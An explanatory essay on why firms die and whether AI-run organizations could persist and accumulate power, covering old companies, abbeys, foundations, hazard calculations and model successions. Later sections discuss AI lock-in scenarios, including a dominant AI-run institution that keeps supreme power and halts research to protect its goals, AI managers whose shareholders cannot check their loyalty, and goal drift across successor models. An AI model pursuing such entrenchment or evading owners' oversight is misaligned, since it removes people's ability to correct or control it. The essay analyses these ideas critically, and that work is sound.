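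Mergers explain part of the remaining conflict. Ma and colleagues followed the 388 largest American industrial companies of 1955 to *Fortune*'s list of the 1,000 largest companies in 2018. Only 21% were still there, but another 21% had become part of companies on the list, and foreign companies had bought a further 22%. Only about a third of the 1955 companies had dropped out without being absorbed by a listed company or bought by a foreign one, though some of the acquired companies had already failed, such as National Steel, which U.S. Steel bought out of bankruptcy.

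Old companies also filled some of the vacant places. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 were founded between 1880 and 1920, but only 50 of those were among the largest 388 in 1955. The other 87, such as Clorox and Harley-Davidson, joined the largest 388 later. The median age of the largest industrial companies rose from 30 years in 1917 to 98 in 2018.

### Has AI changed this yet?

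The official data end in 2023, too early to settle this question, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from company behaviour and comparisons with earlier technologies. Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2023) study technological shifts that affect many industries at once, such as the internet boom of the late 1990s, and count the recent expansion of AI among them. They find that small firms raised money, spent more on research and gained value during these shifts, while large firms, on average, cut research and investment and saw their valuations and sales growth fall.

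This time, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have been spending heavily on AI data centres instead of cutting back. The scale of their investment resembles what Bessen describes in the years around 2000, when leading firms bought an advantage that others couldn't afford.

There are also signs that established companies are vulnerable. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, AI threatens sellers of business software such as Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. These companies have earned high margins for decades partly because switching suppliers is so difficult that even dissatisfied customers stay. If AI makes switching easier, that protection weakens. The argument is based on discussions with senior business leaders, who may be better at spotting threats than at judging how soon they will arrive.

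Bessen's theory concerns companies that build software for their own use, so the threat to software sellers doesn't contradict it. Cheaper programming could hurt Salesforce and help Walmart, which could then write even more of its own software. It would help Walmart's smaller rivals only if they had lacked software. If they lacked data on millions of customers or a network of warehouses, cheaper programming would do little to close the gap.

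The fastest-growing newcomers are AI developers. OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both now compete with Google, which is much older and larger. They are probably the best current evidence that new firms can still rise quickly. But OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google. If OpenAI or Anthropic displaced an older leader, some of the gains would still go to the established companies that financed it.

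## What long-lived organizations have in common

Even the most secure industry leaders have held their positions only for decades, but a few organizations have lasted for centuries. If those survivors share something that protected them, it might show how an organization could persist indefinitely. But the usual lists of old organizations use generous definitions and leave out organizations that did the same things and died.

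### Counting old companies

The most quoted count comes from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. In 2008 it found 5,586 companies more than 200 years old in 41 countries, and 3,146 of them (56%) were Japanese (Taipei Times, 2015). Germany came second with 837.

Other counts differ widely. *The Success-Secrets of Long-Lived Companies in the Spotlight*, from the German chamber of commerce in Japan (AHK Japan), gives 1,500 for Germany. Funabashi's *Businesses Made in Nippon* gives only about 1,200 for Japan. According to Asia Business Daily's *As Expected of the Land of Artisans*, the credit-research company Teikoku Databank found 1,813 in Japan, along with 45,284 Japanese companies more than a century old.

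The differences arise partly because a company's founding date depends on what counts as the same company. Sumitomo Corp, a large trading company, legally dates from 1919 but traces its history to a bookshop that Masatomo Sumitomo opened in Kyoto in the 17th century. Counts also depend on which organizations are included. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *都内における「老舗企業」に関する統計* (2016), a statistical report on the city's old firms, counted 24 that were at least 500 years old. After the government removed holding companies, foreign banks, schools, religious bodies and various associations, two remained.

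Lists of old companies also tend to include firms that other companies have bought, whereas studies of firm mortality usually count those firms as dead. Using the same test for both would make very old companies rarer or make publicly traded companies seem longer-lived.

Japan's large share of long-lived companies probably reflects its history as much as its management. Nomura (2012) cites a Japanese management society's count of nine companies over 200 years old in China and none in South Korea. China's government took over most private businesses in the 1950s, which prudent management could not have prevented. Some Japanese industries also look sheltered. About 80% of the country's distilleries are more than a century old, perhaps partly because the government rarely grants new licences to make sake.

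### A temple builder and a fur trader

Kongō Gumi, the temple builder at the top of most lists of the oldest companies, traditionally dates from 578, when Prince Shōtoku is said to have invited three craftsmen from the Korean kingdom of Baekje to build a temple. The prince was about four years old then, so the story can't be accurate in detail. The firm stayed in one narrow trade for some 1,400 years, building and repairing wooden temples, which needed the work done again every few generations. The family chose capable heads and often passed the firm to sons-in-law who took the family name, a practice that seems to help Japanese family firms generally.

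Kongō Gumi got into trouble after borrowing heavily to buy land during the property boom of the 1980s. Land prices collapsed, temples commissioned less work, and in 2006 the construction company Takamatsu, founded in 1917, bought its business. The name, the trade and many of the carpenters carried on, and a guild of artisans still passes down the techniques. But the family lost control, which is what matters for questions of power, so in that sense the firm died in 2006.

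The Hudson's Bay Company began with a state's protection. In 1670 Charles II of England gave it a trade monopoly, ownership of the land and the right to make laws across the area drained by rivers flowing into Hudson Bay, which covers more than a third of modern Canada. It traded mainly in furs, and in 1821 it absorbed its chief rival, the North West Company. In 1870 it gave up its territory to Canada for £300,000 and a share of the farmland. Most of the people who lived there were Indigenous, and neither the company nor the government had asked for their consent.

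The company then lasted another 155 years, mostly as a landowner and a chain of department stores. It had several owners in its last decades. In March 2025 it sought creditor protection with debts of more than C$1 billion. The last stores closed in June, and more than 8,000 people lost their jobs. Canadian Tire, another retailer, bought the name, the coat of arms and the striped blanket design for C$30 million. Until then the company had kept its name and legal identity, but its purpose, owners and sources of income had all changed.

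### Benedictine abbeys

Monasteries provide better evidence than famous companies because historians have recorded many monasteries that failed. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 Benedictine abbeys known to have existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They lasted 604 years on average. The paper also gives a second count, which excludes the years before 1000 and temporary closures, and treats an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two organizations. This raises the number to 150 and reduces the average life to 463 years.

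| What happened to the abbey | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed by outside forces, such as the Reformation or the state | 53% |
| Still open in 2008 | 17% |
| Closed through mismanagement | 13% |
| Lost through failures of control, including hostile takeovers | 7% |
| Turned into a collegiate church, where members could own property | 6% |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% |

These figures imply about 125 closures in 69,450 years of combined life, or a hazard of 0.18% a year. The lower estimate for listed companies, 5.8%, is more than thirty times as high. At a constant 0.18%, an abbey has about an 84% chance of lasting a century. But many abbeys closed together in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and again in the early 19th, when states such as Bavaria seized their property, so the risk was far above average in those periods and much lower in quieter ones.

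Rost and colleagues attribute the abbeys' durability to their governance. Each abbey is independent and has no shareholders. Monks join for life, so those who dislike how the abbot runs the abbey have good reason to speak up instead of leaving. All abbeys follow the Rule of Saint Benedict, a short book of instructions for living in a community, and abbeys that drifted into luxury repeatedly returned to it. The order also sends outside inspectors on visits called visitations. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2014) examines these inspections through surveys and interviews in 96 religious communities. An abbey persisted mainly through its purpose and rules, since a community could survive for years without its building.

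The evidence that these arrangements caused the long lives is weaker than it looks. Abbeys that closed because of internal problems had lasted between 313 and 387 years on average, against 568 for those closed from outside. But rulers closed most abbeys in two waves, and the abbeys they closed were often already centuries old. Rost and colleagues put the share that failed through internal problems at no more than 26%, but they concede that the abbeys' wealth and damaged reputations may have helped provoke the outside attacks. All the abbeys, including the ones that failed, had roughly the same rules, so the study can't show how they would have fared under different ones.

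The same arrangements have drawbacks. In the published version of the study, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2010) mention a tendency to groupthink, the danger of dictatorship and the lifelong commitment. They also note that an abbey's goals differ fundamentally from a company's. An abbey needs enough income to support its monks but doesn't have to outperform competitors.

### Universities

Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California, counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that were founded by 1520 and still survived in recognizable form. About 70 of them were universities. Most of the others were churches and governments, and none was an ordinary business.

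Universities have kept their purpose of teaching and awarding degrees, and often their names and some land or buildings, but they have replaced nearly everything they teach. They therefore don't fit well with the idea that old organizations last by sticking to a narrow trade. They have no owners who could sell them, and the older ones are often funded partly by endowments, which are property given to them permanently. States have also protected them. For centuries, Oxford and Cambridge were the only universities in England that could award degrees.

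Universities, like old companies, can overstate their age. The University of Cologne dates itself to 1388, but the French closed it in 1798 and the city reopened it only in 1919. By the rule that Rost and colleagues applied to abbeys, today's university is little more than a century old.

### Companies without heirs or takeovers

Some businesses have borrowed part of this design. An enterprise foundation governs itself and has no owners. It holds a controlling stake in a company, often because the founder gave it the shares. Nobody inherits the foundation, and no rival can buy the company unless the foundation agrees to sell. Its charter often requires it to keep the company independent. Enterprise foundations control Maersk, Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, three of Denmark's four largest companies.

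A foundation can control a company without owning most of its shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares with ten votes each and 300 million with one vote each. A foundation that holds all the ten-vote shares owns 25% of the company but has about 77% of the votes. The company can raise money from the public while the foundation stays in control.

The Danish researcher Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had less debt, changed their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Selection surely explains part of the difference in survival. Founders rarely set up a foundation for a business that is about to fail, so these companies were already healthy when the foundation took over. A fair test would match each of them with a company of the same age, size and profitability at the time of the transfer, then compare how long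 the two survive.

Foundation ownership also removes some ways to correct bad management. Shareholders can't sell a badly run company to somebody who would run it better, and the foundation may refuse to issue new shares, which limits growth. A foundation's board can repeat the same mistakes for a long time, although in Denmark a public authority supervises foundations.

### Survivors can't show why they survived

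Advice drawn from old companies tends to recommend low debt, modest ambitions and a stable trade. A spokesman for one old Japanese company told the Taipei Times that modesty and frugality are important for survival. Academic studies often start with old companies too. In *An Analysis on Long Standing Companies in Japan*, for example, Suekane asks how some 400 Japanese companies lasted more than 300 years.

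Studying only the organizations that lasted introduces survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 firms started in 1700, 20 still exist, and 16 of those 20 have always avoided debt. Whether this is evidence that avoiding debt helps firms survive depends on how many of the original 1,000 avoided it.

| Firms that avoided debt in 1700 | Their survival rate | Survival rate of firms that borrowed | Effect of avoiding debt |
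|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.3% (16 of 300) | 0.6% (4 of 700) | Helped greatly |
| 800 | 2.0% (16 of 800) | 2.0% (4 of 200) | None |
| 900 | 1.8% (16 of 900) | 4.0% (4 of 100) | Harmed |

The 20 survivors are identical in every row. To tell the rows apart, a researcher would need a complete list of the firms that existed in 1700, such as a tax register or guild membership roll, and a record of each firm's debts at that time. The researcher would then have to follow every firm to its end and note the cause. Hannah's study starts from such a list for 1912, but it covers only large industrial firms.

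Old firms' habits may also result from their age. A company that has owned its land for 300 years can easily do without loans. According to Asia Business Daily, many old Japanese companies eventually put up rental buildings on their former factory sites, and some now live entirely on the rent. A survey of such companies today would show that they are cautious and rich in property, but not how they survived their first century.

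Long-established firms can still fail. *Các công ty 100 tuổi của Nhật Bản biến mất* (VnExpress, 2026) reports that more than 100 such firms in Japan had gone bankrupt in 2026 by early October, a record pace. It cites rising costs, labour shortages and a lack of successors. The bankruptcies amount to only about 0.2% of the 45,284 long-established firms that Teikoku Databank counted, but they exclude firms that closed or were sold without going bankrupt. In one survey, 51% of Japan's century-old companies had no successor.

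### Old organizations are rarely powerful

Most old companies are small. Of companies more than 100 years old, 89% employ fewer than 300 people. In Tokyo, at least 61% of such firms had less than 50 million yen in capital in 2016, or under half a million dollars. *From Textiles to Manga*, a list of Japanese anniversaries in 2026, includes Kikkawa, which sells processed salmon and has reached its 400th year.

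Large companies appear more likely than small ones to reach old age, even though most old companies are small. Well under 1% of all companies employ 300 people or more, so if 11% of old companies do, large companies are heavily over-represented among them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 small firms and 5% of 100 large ones last two centuries. The survivors are 100 small firms and five large ones, so about 95% of them are small, although a large firm was five times as likely to last.

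Large companies can grow old. Toyota Industries, Toray and Shin-Etsu Chemical all turn 100 in 2026. Shimizu (2002), in *The Longevity of the Japanese Big Businesses*, analysed 1,273 companies on the main section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange and concluded that their average lifespan may exceed a century. This is presumably a projection, since many of the companies were much younger.

Companies rarely gain power as they age. If a company's sales grew just 2% a year faster than the economy, its share of the economy would multiply by about 52 in 200 years. Very few of the companies on the lists can have grown that fast. The others earned enough to continue, and their families spent, divided or lost the rest. The Hudson's Bay Company had far more power in 1820, when it could make laws for a large part of a continent, than at any time in the century before it closed.

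## The argument that AI-run organizations could escape firm mortality

Some organizations have lasted for centuries, but very few of them kept growing for all that time. The worry about AI-run organizations is that they could do both. The argument has four premises:

1. Human firms die largely from human causes, such as ageing founders, office politics and the loss of experienced staff.
2. An organization run by AI systems would lack those causes.
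3. No new cause of similar strength would replace them.
4. Organizations that survive accumulate power.

If all four hold, some AI-run organizations could persist indefinitely and gain a growing share of wealth and influence. The best-known writing on the subject supports different parts of this argument, with some explaining why human firms don't improve the way living things do and some explaining how AI might change that.

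### Why human firms do not evolve

Some firms stay far more efficient than others in their industry for years. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, asks why the best ones don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen answers that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that although firms differ and the worse ones fail, a firm can't copy itself. When a large company sets up a new division, the result may be nothing like the parent, because the parent's strengths lie in particular people and the ways they work together.

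Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a similar argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He used the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)

In this equation, z is a characteristic, such as a firm's output per worker, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A firm's relative fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if firms with more of the characteristic leave more successors. The last term accounts for imperfect copying. In it, d is the difference in z between a firm's successors and the firm itself, and E means the average over all firms. The average improves if better firms leave more successors, unless the successors lose what made their parents better.

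Suppose half of all firms make 20 units per worker and the other half make 10, so the average is 15. Each efficient firm leaves 1.5 successors on average, and each inefficient one leaves 0.5. The covariance between output per worker and number of successors is then 2.5.

- If successors are perfect copies, d is zero and the average rises from 15 to 17.5.
- If successors keep only a tenth of their parent's difference from the average, an efficient firm's successors make 15.5 units and an inefficient firm's make 14.5. The correction is −2.25, so the average rises by only 0.25.

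With such poor copying, an advantage of 5 units shrinks to 0.5 after one generation and 0.05 after two. Selection can't build on earlier gains because they have almost vanished before the next round. But DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so a useful gene can last long enough for others to build on it. Even so, Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, while companies have had at most about ten generations.

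Bankruptcy improves the average firm by removing bad ones, but Yudkowsky thinks this happens only once for each group of firms. He compares firms to stars. Astronomers are more likely to see a long-burning star, but its long life doesn't make new stars burn longer. He therefore credits most of the complicated features of companies to the people who designed them.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that firms can also learn from each other without reproducing. Another replied that imitation is slow, noting that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control by the late 1980s, although advocates had promoted it since the 1930s.

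### Copying whole teams

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that AI would remove the obstacle to replication. He developed the essay with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and says he is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

A firm that depends on an AI system, unlike one that depends on a brilliant engineer, can run as many copies as it has computers for. Patel thinks it would often be most useful to copy a whole team whose members have proved they work well together. A firm could assign a thousand copies of that team to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could also replace middle managers, review every piece of code and answer customers. The central system could then incorporate what each copy learned.

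This could weaken several of the human causes of decline, including the limit on a chief executive's time, which Loderer and colleagues blame for old firms' neglect of new ideas. Patel suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for an AI chief executive. Google would still have to choose between new ideas and its existing business, because computing power costs money too, but it would have much more attention to divide between them.

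Patel expects the conflict between shareholders and managers to get worse in AI-run firms. Shareholders would have as little information about the firm as they do now, while the AI systems running it would have nearly all of it, so shareholders would find it harder to tell whether those systems were serving their interests.

Perfect copying also limits evolution. In the example of efficient and inefficient firms, the efficient ones would make up 99.6% of the total after five generations of perfect copying, leaving almost no differences for selection to act on. Yudkowsky similarly argues that tiny self-copying machines would barely evolve if every copy were exact. AI firms would have to create variety deliberately, by designing and testing changes. Copying would still let them keep every improvement they found.

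Evolution also improves a population by letting some of its members die. Even if AI firms evolved quickly and the typical firm improved, any particular firm could still die, as individual bacteria do. If one firm's copies took over an industry and the same owner controlled them all, it would make sense to call them one lasting organization. But if each copy had its own owner, the original firm could fail while its methods survived in other firms.

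### Keeping the original goals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that it would then be technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anybody would choose to build such an institution.

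The easiest part of keeping an AI-run organization going indefinitely is remembering its goal. Computers can use digital error correction, which stores information with enough repetition to repair damage. Suppose each stored digit has a 1% chance of corruption. A computer that keeps three copies and uses the majority value will get a digit wrong about 0.03% of the time, and one that keeps five copies about 0.001% of the time. Each extra pair of copies takes the same amount of storage but cuts the errors by a large factor. Keeping copies in many places also protects against fires and earthquakes.

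Error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. An AI system that acts in the world also has to learn, and what it learns might change its values. Engineers might manage to keep a system's goals separate from everything else it knows. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and AI values may be similar. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways an institution could limit this drift:

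- For a difficult decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and treat any disagreement as a warning.
- Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors with less exposure to whatever might change their values. The institution could keep testing them in simulated crises and examine their internal computations.
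- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could decide separately, and the majority could prevail.

Majority votes work only if the systems err independently. If they all have the same flaw from training, they will err together and the vote won't correct the error. Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority voting to correct drift that is effectively random. They suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems from seeing arguments or information that would mislead every copy, even if that meant stopping research in philosophy or technology.

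They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to avoid. But they are less confident about this than about its ability to preserve information, and they admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They also assume that somebody has found a way to give AI systems the intended goals, which remains an unsolved problem.

Finnveden and colleagues' strongest claim doesn't apply to an ordinary company, because it assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could use slow and expensive methods to check its AI systems, since it could stop anybody else from using faster ones. It could also watch for threats and halt technological progress if new discoveries endangered its goals. Doing these things would put a company with rivals at a disadvantage. If it reset its systems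 every week, it would lose much of what they had learned about its customers, and if it stopped innovating, its competitors would carry on. The paper shows how an institution might keep supreme power, but how a firm would get that power is a separate problem.

### How long would firms live without human causes?

If most firms die from human causes, removing those causes should lengthen firms' lives a great deal. Similarly, demographers estimate how much longer people would live without one cause of death by setting deaths from it to zero and leaving the rates for all other causes unchanged, as in *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy*.

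If the hazard is constant, a group with a yearly hazard of λ has an average life of 1 ÷ λ years. If a cause accounts for a share *s* of exits, removing it reduces the hazard to (1 − *s*)λ, so the average life becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as long. Bankruptcy and liquidation account for 8% of listed companies' exits in the data from Daepp and colleagues, so removing both would lengthen the average life by about 9% (1 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.09). The table applies this method to the study's estimated hazard of 5.8% a year.

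| Causes removed | Share of exits | Average life on the stock market | Gain | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.2 years | – | 0.3% |
| Bankruptcy and liquidation | 8.0% | 18.7 years | 9% | 0.5% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 45.1% | 31.4 years | 82% | 4.1% |
| Bankruptcy, liquidation and every unexplained exit | 51.2% | 35.3 years | 105% | 5.9% |
| Bankruptcy, liquidation, mergers and acquisitions | 53.1% | 36.8 years | 113% | 6.6% |

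A company that never failed would therefore live only slightly longer on average, because a buyer would usually acquire it first. Among the recently listed companies in *Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016*, the gain from ending failure is also 9%, whereas ending acquisitions would make the average life almost six times as long. AI would have to prevent about 88% of all exits to give a listed company an even chance of lasting a century.

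AI might not prevent every failure either. According to *Why Do Companies Fail?* (2016), a research paper from Australia's central bank, failure accounts for fewer than 10% of business exits in Australia. More than four in ten administrators of failed companies there cite poor strategic management as a cause. If better management had saved 40% of the companies that failed in the American data, the average life would have risen by only about 3%. This is a rough estimate, because administrators form their opinions after the event and most failures probably have several causes.

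A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it treats the risks as independent, when some firms sell themselves because they are about to fail. Suppose that, of every 100 exits, 45 are acquisitions and 8 are failures, but 15 of the acquired firms would otherwise have failed soon afterwards. An AI manager that prevented failure would then prevent 23 exits and lengthen the average life by 30% instead of 9%. A ban on acquisitions would prevent only 30 exits, since the other 15 firms would fail anyway, and would lengthen the average life by 43% instead of 82%.

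Better exit records can't settle which case is closer to the truth. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) explains a theorem that Tsiatis proved in 1975, which shows that for any set of connected risks, some set of independent risks would produce the same death rates from each cause. Researchers need other evidence, such as the finances of acquired companies just before their sale.

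The human causes in the argument's first premise also include some that lead to acquisitions, such as an ageing owner without an heir. Removing all the human causes would presumably lengthen firms' lives by more than 9%. But owners could still accept a good offer for a firm run by an AI manager. The Danish foundations that refuse to sell their companies already block most takeovers, and they have human staff.

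Dictators offer a rough parallel. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people stopped ageing. Most would still lose power to rivals, uprisings or invasions.

### What never dying requires

A firm could also live longer without having any chance of persisting indefinitely. It has that chance only if its cumulative hazard, the sum of all the risk it will ever face, is finite. Daepp and colleagues note that no firms survive in the very long run only if the cumulative hazard becomes infinite.

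Suppose a firm's hazard starts at 5% a year and halves every decade. Its cumulative hazard over all time is 0.05 × 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.72, so its chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. A firm with a constant hazard of 0.1% a year is much safer at first, but its cumulative hazard grows without limit, so it is certain to die eventually.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years | Chance of 10,000 years | Chance of lasting forever |
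|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 5%, halving every decade | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 5%, halving every decade, plus a constant 0.1% | 44% | 18% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 29.5% divided by age, from age one | 26% | 13% | 7% | 0% |

The last row extends the curve that fits the survival of American firms over their first 30 years. The hazard on this curve falls towards zero, but too slowly for any firm to last forever. A firm could last forever only if its hazard fell quickly enough and no constant risk remained.

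Any organization that exists alongside others would find it difficult to keep halving its hazard. Outside forces alone closed the Benedictine abbeys at a rate of about 0.11% a year, and an AI-run organization with no internal weaknesses would still face wars, new laws and hostile governments. It would have to keep reducing those dangers, which probably requires the power that Finnveden and colleagues assume.

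But an organization needn't last forever to be a political problem. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, it would have a 90% chance of outliving everybody now alive. It is therefore more useful to ask whether AI could reduce a powerful organization's hazard from several percent a year to a fraction of one percent. The removal calculation suggests that better management alone would not reduce it nearly that much.

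### Faster rivals, untested plans and slow growth

Even if AI removed the human causes of firm death, it could strengthen the others. A rival would gain as much from copying a good team as the firm that already has it. Yudkowsky points out that a gene that saves a whole species doesn't become more common, because it helps every member equally. The covariance in the Price equation uses relative fitness for this reason. If all firms rented the same AI, they could all become more efficient without any of them becoming less likely to fail.

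Suppose a firm has a 6% risk of failing each year, of which 2% comes from its own mistakes and 4% from competitors. AI reduces the risk from mistakes to 0.5%. But AI also helps competitors develop products faster, which raises the risk from them to 6%. The firm's total risk is now 6.5%, slightly higher than before, although the firm is much better run.

A firm could avoid this if it had something its rivals couldn't copy. Patel gives the example of General Motors, which could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's but would still lack Tesla's driving software and the data behind it. This resembles Bessen's account of how private software protects leading firms today. It suggests AI would make some established leaders safer and leave firms whose main advantage was their staff more vulnerable. New models could also make an organization's AI obsolete and give newcomers a chance.

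A firm that plans everything internally can also be wrong without noticing. Branwen explains this danger with two levels of learning, a fast inner one that can pursue the wrong goal and a slow, crude outer one that measures what matters. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used both to train AI agents to play a team game of capture the flag. Within each game, the agents learned quickly from points for things like capturing flags, but an agent might collect many points while its team lost. DeepMind therefore kept a population of 30 agents and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of those that won more.

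In business, the inner level is a firm's plans and targets, and the outer level is profit, loss and eventually bankruptcy. A retailer's AI managers might raise the number of daily users, their target, by selling goods below cost. Every copy would agree that the plan was working until the money ran out. A firm can learn very little from bankruptcy alone, since it is a single result of millions of decisions, and a large company can take decades to reach it. Branwen's example is Sears, the American retailer. Profits arrive sooner and carry more information, and an AI-run firm could study them every day, but it would still learn late about investments that take ten years to pay off.

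Patel accepts much of this. He doubts that a single giant firm would inevitably take over the economy, because a firm that grows too large risks losing touch with the market. He also expects AI firms to become much larger than today's, since easier communication between copies would make it cheaper to do work internally. He raises the possibility of running departments like competing firms and giving more money to those that perform best. That would bring some of the outer level inside the firm, but somebody would still have to choose how to measure performance.

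The last premise, that survivors accumulate power, doesn't follow from survival. If a firm grows by 2% every year in an economy that grows by 3%, its share of the economy after a century is (1.02 ÷ 1.03)^100, or 38%, of what it was. If AI speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a firm will have to grow faster to keep its share.

To accumulate power through its size, a firm has to grow faster than the economy for a long time. A firm whose sales equal 0.1% of the economy needs nearly 480 years to reach 10% if it grows by 4% a year while the economy grows by 3%, so its lifespan matters a great deal. If it grows by 13% a year, it needs about 50 years, and some human-run firms already live that long.

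## What happens to an AI-run organization when its model is replaced

Developers now retire many AI models within one to two years of releasing them, so an AI-run firm that needed fifty years to become powerful would have to replace the model running it about forty times. Each replacement by a newer model would be a version succession. Whether a succession resembles the death of a founder or a routine software update depends on how much of the organization exists outside the model.

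### How long models last

The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of language models' abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

That figure exaggerates the pace of change for a business. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even an increase within the margin of error. It also counts models rather than companies, so OpenAI displaced itself when o1 overtook o1-mini in December 2024. A model that loses first place can also still run a shop as well as it did before.

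Retirement is a firmer limit, because customers can no longer use a retired model. The table combines release dates from Epoch AI with retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent schedule.

| Model | Released | Retirement date | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
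| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |

Companies that offer other developers' models can drop them sooner than the developers do. GitHub (2026) announced that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and four Claude models on 1 September 2026, with an exception for some subscribers. Three of the five were less than seven months old. In *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from the German reseller T-Systems, Claude Opus 5 is scheduled to retire from its service about four months after the model's release.

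A replacement model can also be superseded before the old model shuts down. OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, but according to the release tracker endoflife.date, it released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, more than three weeks before GPT-5's shutdown date.

### What the next model inherits

Much of an AI-run organization would carry over to a new model because it was never part of the old one.

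| Part of the organization | Where it is kept | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity, property and contracts | Public registers and signed documents | Unchanged |
| Customer and sales data | The organization's databases | Unchanged |
| Memory of past decisions | Written notes and procedures | Unchanged, though the new model may read them differently |
| Stated purpose | Written instructions | Same words, possibly a new interpretation |
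| Tools and settings | Software | May need adjusting |
| Skills from extra training on the firm's data | The model's weights | Lost, unless the firm holds the weights or can retrain |
| Judgement and habits | The model's weights | Replaced |

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office using written instructions and notes. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model to make profits by stocking a vending machine and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A successor could read the same instructions from the start. The model also kept notes on matters such as its cash balance, because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Since the model already had to work from written records, handing the shop to a successor should be easier than if a shopkeeper had relied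 on memory.

Tools and settings cause more trouble when a model is replaced. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from its programming tool Codex for many users in August 2026, it told them to update their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Anthropic's recent models return an error if a customer's software tries to change the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A business that relied on temperature has to find another way to control that variation.

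The extra training a firm gives its model is the part most easily lost when the model is replaced. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that if every firm can buy the same AI, a firm might stand out through its internal data and the model it trains. But a firm that rents its model usually doesn't hold the weights. OpenAI shuts down customers' specially trained versions when it shuts down the underlying model, and from January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs on its self-service platform. A firm that depended on such a model would keep its data but would have to train a replacement elsewhere.

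### Is it still the same organization?

Control is a good test of whether a firm has survived a merger, and it also helps when an AI-run firm changes its model. Suppose the owner of an AI-run parcel company replaces a Claude model with a Gemini model. The company keeps its vans, customers and debts, and the person who chose the first manager also chose the second. By the control test it is the same company, although its entire management changed at once. The case is less clear if the owner had stopped paying attention and let the old model decide everything. The owner would still have legal control, but the decisions would now follow the tendencies of a different developer's model.

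If the model running the company trains its own successor and the owner only approves the result, there is more continuity between managers because each one shapes the next, but small changes can add up. If each model departs from its predecessor's goals in a random direction by a typical distance of 1, the typical distance from the original goals after 100 successions is √100, or 10. Checking each successor against the original written purpose could keep the distance near 1, but only if the text were precise enough. An instruction to make profits, for example, doesn't specify what the company may do to get them.

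In March's simulations, recruits helped an organization by bringing beliefs it lacked, which suggests that this continuity has a drawback. A successor that the outgoing manager trained on the firm's own records would probably repeat many of the old assumptions, while a model from another supplier is more likely to bring different ones. A company that trains its own managers may therefore keep more of its character but adapt less well.

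### Choosing and checking a successor

The more often an organization replaces its leader, the safer each succession must be for the organization to last. If each succession carries a 5% risk of ending the company, a company with a new human CEO every 5.5 years has a 39% chance of lasting a century. A company run by an AI model that is replaced every 15 months would go through 80 successions and have only a 1.7% chance. For an even chance of lasting the century, the risk per succession could be about 3.7% for the company with human CEOs, but only about 0.9% for the AI-run company.

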